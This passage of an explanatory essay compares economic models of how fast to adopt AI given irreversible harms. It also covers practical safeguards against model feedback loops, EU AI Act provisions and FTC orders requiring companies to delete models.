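Suppose the pilot detects a harmful model with probability *q*, and the city deploys fully whenever the pilot detects no harm. The pilot is then worth 3 + 10.8*q*, which beats immediate full deployment only if *q* is above 83 per cent. A small pilot that would probably miss the harm is therefore a poor safeguard, and may also give people false confidence.

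### The case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour slow adoption when damage may be large and irreversible. They model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, each sector using it has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back. In one of their examples, schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

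Let *μ* be the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, and *λ* the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. The best policy is for a sector to adopt the new technology when

current gain from switching > *μλη* × (discounted loss from being stuck with it)

Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, the probability that one will ever happen. In the paper's numerical example, *μ* starts at 20 per cent and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. *μ* then falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. The example also assumes that half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology and that a disaster causes annual damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by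 3.8 per cent instead, it should take almost 60.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because it does more damage when people misuse it. It also brings faster growth, which makes the distant future more important relative to the present, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit.

The long delay depends heavily on the share of sectors that could not switch back. If that share were 5 per cent instead of 50, the same formula with the lower growth rate would give full adoption after about 15 years. Making a technology easier to abandon therefore reduces the need to adopt it slowly.

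Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### The case for learning through use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes this assumption. In its two-period model, each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, with probability *μ*, a larger damage *d*. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society that adopts it, so society learns nothing without some adoption.

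When adoption is reversible, full adoption in the first period is best if

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*)

where *δ* is the weight on the second period. If *b* = 1, *d* = 2 and *δ* = 0.9, society should try the technology even when the probability of harm is as high as 65 per cent. Without learning, the limit would be 50 per cent. The trial has an expected loss when *μ* is between the two, but it reveals the truth, and society can stop if the news is bad.

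When adoption is irreversible, the best share to adopt in the first period, if it lies between none and all, is

*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *μd*)/(2*δμ*(*d* − *b*))

(The January 2024 version has slips in its printed solutions, so these formulas come from maximising its expressions for expected value.) The table uses the same values of *b*, *d* and *δ*. "Laboratory" means that researchers have a 60 per cent chance of detecting harm without any adoption.

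| Is adoption reversible? | How society learns | First-period adoption if harm has a 40% probability | If it has a 52% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | not at all | 100% | 0% |
| Yes | through use | 100% | 100% |
| Yes | laboratory | 100% | 0% |
| No | not at all | 100% | 0% |
| No | through use | 78% | 46% |
| No | laboratory | 0% | 0% |

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay corresponds to the last row, and Gans's argument for speed is strongest in the second row. If society learns only through use and cannot reverse adoption, optimists should adopt less than they otherwise would, and moderate pessimists should adopt more.

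Gans assumes that the chance of detecting harm rises only in proportion to use, so the formula favours large first steps. In the city example with permanent effects, a pilot at a tenth of full scale would then have only a 10 per cent chance of revealing harm. The pilot would be worth 4.1 instead of 13.8, and the best first step would be to deploy at 92 per cent of full scale. For many harms, this assumption understates a pilot's chance of revealing them. If a model treats one in ten people badly, 100 cases will almost certainly include some of those people, whether the city has 1,000 claimants or a million.

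His model also assumes that harm can appear within one period. When an effect takes ten years to appear, rapid adoption may cause most of the damage before there is any warning.

### Which argument fits feedback loops?

Researchers can find some faults before anyone uses a model. A review of the Dutch childcare model's inputs could have shown that it treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and simulations can reveal that a policing model trained on crimes it helped police discover might enter a runaway feedback loop. Other effects appear only in use. A lender that never lends to a group cannot observe whether its members would repay, and laboratory tests of a feed algorithm cannot fully predict how millions of readers and writers will respond to one another. Gans notes that laboratory tests may identify a system's direct effects but not the changes that follow once everyone adapts.

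Gans is therefore largely right that organisations must learn about feedback loops through use, but this seldom justifies rapid deployment everywhere, because many of the effects depend more on time than on scale. Skill loss, new habits and entries in credit files take months or years to build up, and giving the model to ten times as many people does not shorten that time. A small deployment that lasts long enough for these effects to appear usually makes more sense than a pause or a full launch.

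*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Both the firm and a regulator learn from greater scale and from the passage of time, and the two can interact, as when wide use causes a side effect that appears only years later. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it gains more than society does from success or bears too little of the harm.

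This difference in incentives can easily change the decision. Suppose a company in the city's position would bear only 10 of the 40 in harm. Permanent deployment would then be worth 10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 21 to the company, while waiting for an answer would be worth 14, so it would deploy now. Later it would refuse to spend 15 on undoing the harm, even though undoing it would save society 40.

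Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. It revises the limit as evidence arrives. For a model like the city's, the limit might be a tenth of full scale until the pilot results were in, and full scale if they showed no harm. The firm pays no tax below the limit, so it can go more slowly if it has private reasons for caution.

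They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across the ways the firm might learn and the preferences it might have. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this policy is also the only one with an equally good worst-case result that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a related result for risky research, with a policy that combines a fixed tax and a hard quota on experiments.

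The theorem supports staged release with an enforceable ceiling. To calculate that ceiling, a regulator needs estimates of the benefits, the harms and the speed of learning, but nobody has good estimates for most predictive models. The assumption that scale can never fall also makes the model too cautious for systems whose effects merely lag.

### Safeguards and their costs

Several practical measures can either reduce the cost of undoing a model's effects or reveal that cost before full deployment.

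| Safeguard | Entrenchment it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | irreversibility | delayed benefits |
| Lasting holdout group | lag, and detecting effects that never fade | no benefit from the model for that group |
| Repeated on-and-off trial | hysteresis | years of testing, and damage if the trial crosses a threshold |
| Deliberate exploration | path dependence | losses on the trial cases |
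| Records of the model's influence | lag in records and past decisions | staff time, storage and privacy risks |
| Retained human practice | hysteresis from lost skill | slower or less accurate work |
| Expiry dates | hysteresis from switching costs | reviews and interruptions |

**Staged release** limits how much permanent harm a bad model can do before anyone notices. In the city example, the pilot gives up 9 of the first year's savings but avoids a loss of 36 if the model is harmful, which is worth 10.8 on average. The net gain is 1.8, the difference between 13.8 and 12.

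How an organisation divides a release into stages matters as much as the size of each stage. If the supermarket in the bread example uses its model for only a tenth of its orders, it may lose ten customers, too few for the bakery to cut its deliveries. The manager could wrongly conclude that using the model for every order would lose only a hundred customers and have no further effect. Using the model for every order in one town would reveal the threshold, at the risk of lasting damage there. Organisations should therefore stage a release by whole places or institutions if they suspect that markets or social networks will respond.

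A holdout group shows what would have happened without the model. Suppose a supermarket chain has 200 similar branches and a model raises profits by 2 per cent. Leaving ten branches without the model costs the chain 0.1 per cent of its profits. In a hospital, withholding the model could lead to preventable deaths, so the group may have to be smaller or kept for a shorter time.

The comparison group needs to be separate from the deployment, which rules out patients whose doctors use the software on other days. Keeping whole clinics or towns apart helps, but it leaves fewer independent units to compare. The organisation should also keep measuring the group after a rollback to see whether the effects fade.

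**An on-and-off trial**, which raises and then lowers the use of the model step by step, tests for hysteresis directly but slowly. In the bread example with *g* = 0.6, crossing both thresholds means raising use from 0.7 to 1 and then lowering it to 0.3, which takes ten steps of 0.1. If an effect halves every four weeks, waiting 12 weeks per step leaves an eighth of each change still to come, and the trial lasts more than two years. With a half-life of 20 weeks, the equivalent wait is 60 weeks per step, and the trial would last over 11 years.

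To measure the gap, the trial also has to cross the upper threshold, which causes the effect the organisation fears. If that effect proves irreversible, the test site will not recover by itself. The method is therefore suitable for one shop or a few consenting users, but a poor choice where people could lose their homes. A single switch-off, as in the X experiment, is easier to run, but it can show only whether the effect fades at that setting.

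**Deliberate exploration** produces data that the model's decisions would otherwise prevent. A lender might approve a random 1% of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it would normally refuse 10,000 people a year and loses 2 on each trial loan, the 100 trial loans cost it 200 a year. As with the guaranteed trial loans, the cost may disappear if the lender learns that its estimate was too low.

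Exploration helps with path dependence only if it goes far enough. The threshold shop learned nothing from its cautious trials because they never crossed its cutoff. Exploration can also hurt the people involved. A borrower who defaults on a trial loan may be left with a damaged credit file, so the lender should count that harm as well as its own loss.

**Records of influence** make repair feasible by showing which decisions a model changed. For each case, an organisation could store the model's version, its output and the decision staff would have made without it. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and the model changes 3 per cent of them. If reviewing a case takes ten minutes, rechecking the changed decisions would take 5,000 hours. Without records, the agency would have to recheck all million decisions, which would take about 167,000 hours.

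Asking staff for their own decision before they see the score takes time, and they may give it little thought if they know a score is coming. The records are also a risk, since they preserve the scores that a rollback is supposed to remove. Restricting access to the records and setting a date to delete them would help prevent the problem Chicago had with scores in arrest reports.

**Retained practice** keeps the alternative to the model usable, but a little practice may not be enough. In Meng and Chen's equation for human skill, the precision of a firm's judgement eventually becomes proportional to the share of work it does unaided. If precision fades by 4 per cent a year without practice, a firm that does no unaided work keeps 66 per cent of its original precision after ten years. A firm that does a fifth of its work unaided keeps 73 per cent after ten years, but only 20 per cent in the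 long run.

Real skills may last better than this if the first few hours of practice each month matter most. Another approach is to have a small team that always works without the model. Its members would keep their full skill and could retrain colleagues if the model were withdrawn, though the team would need to be large enough to survive resignations. Similarly, Gans recommends funding several different AI designs even when one dominates, because otherwise society may have no good alternative by the time the dominant design's harms appear.

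**An expiry date** switches a model off unless someone makes a case for renewing it. This is most useful when reliance makes the model harder to withdraw over time. For the firms whose human judgement loses 4 per cent of its value each year, a five-year expiry date would force a decision about renewal at a point when easing career pressure could still be enough to reverse their reliance on the model. Expiry dates on individual scores would also have stopped Chicago police from using out-of-date assessments.

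Renewal can become a formality, particularly if the organisation has no holdout group and so cannot tell what effect the model is having. A sudden expiry can also cause harm if nobody has prepared to work without the model. Expiry dates therefore work better when staff keep practising without the model, and a short planned shutdown before the date would show whether they are ready.

### What European law requires

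The EU's AI Act, which addresses some of these problems, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include credit scoring that can deny people a loan and certain systems used in hiring and education. Ordinary social media feeds and petrol-pricing programs are generally not on the list, even though both can create feedback loops.

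According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. These would include correcting the records that a model helped to create and collecting data from a holdout group.

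The wording leaves two gaps. It applies to systems that continue to learn, which clearly includes a model that updates every night. It is less clear whether it includes a fixed model that the company replaces two years later with one trained on records the first model shaped. Most of the loops in policing, lending and medicine could work in this slower way. The article also concerns outputs that return as inputs, so it does not cover lost skills, new habits or debts unless they affect the system's data. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects feedback loops to a wider problem of robustness, because they can make the data a system receives in use differ from its training data.

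According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the EU AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must tell distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

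These duties concern the system, and Article 20 does not require the provider to inform the people the system scored, remove old scores from other organisations' files or reopen past decisions. A company could therefore disable an unlawful credit model and comply with Article 20 while a wrongly refused applicant was still repaying an expensive loan from another lender. Other laws, such as those on data protection or discrimination, might help that applicant, but usually only after someone has identified the harm.

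Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management, appeared only in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

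The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. This seriously limits the Act's ability to address entrenchment, because older systems have had the most time to alter records and habits.

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Recital 155 presents this monitoring as a way to deal with risks from systems that keep learning. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes irreversible disruption, but only of critical infrastructure. A slow, permanent loss of medical skill might not count as an incident until it had seriously harmed a patient. Monitoring only accuracy could also miss self-fulfilling predictions, since they turn out to be correct.

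Article 5 of the Act instead bans some systems outright, and has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits using AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A risk list like Chicago's could well be illegal in the EU, depending on what else officers considered. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's.

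For effects that nobody can undo, a ban before deployment protects people better than a duty to recall, because the harm never begins. But society also loses any benefits and learns nothing from use. A ban on new predictions doesn't repair old records either. A police force that had spent years stopping people because of their scores could comply with Article 5 and still hold the reports of those stops.

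### American orders to delete models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021 it alleged that Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed from users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

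A company that had to delete only the data would keep much of what it had gained by breaking the law. Deleting the model as well removes that advantage, gives other companies a reason to check how they obtained their data, and stops the model from making further decisions. But if another model has already learned from the deleted model's outputs, the influence may continue unless the deletion order covers both models.

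In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that staff had then followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. An order that year required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, tell third parties to do the same, and stop using facial recognition for security purposes for five years. These measures could prevent the system from prompting new accusations and remove some of its data from other companies' files, but they could not undo any public accusations staff had already made.
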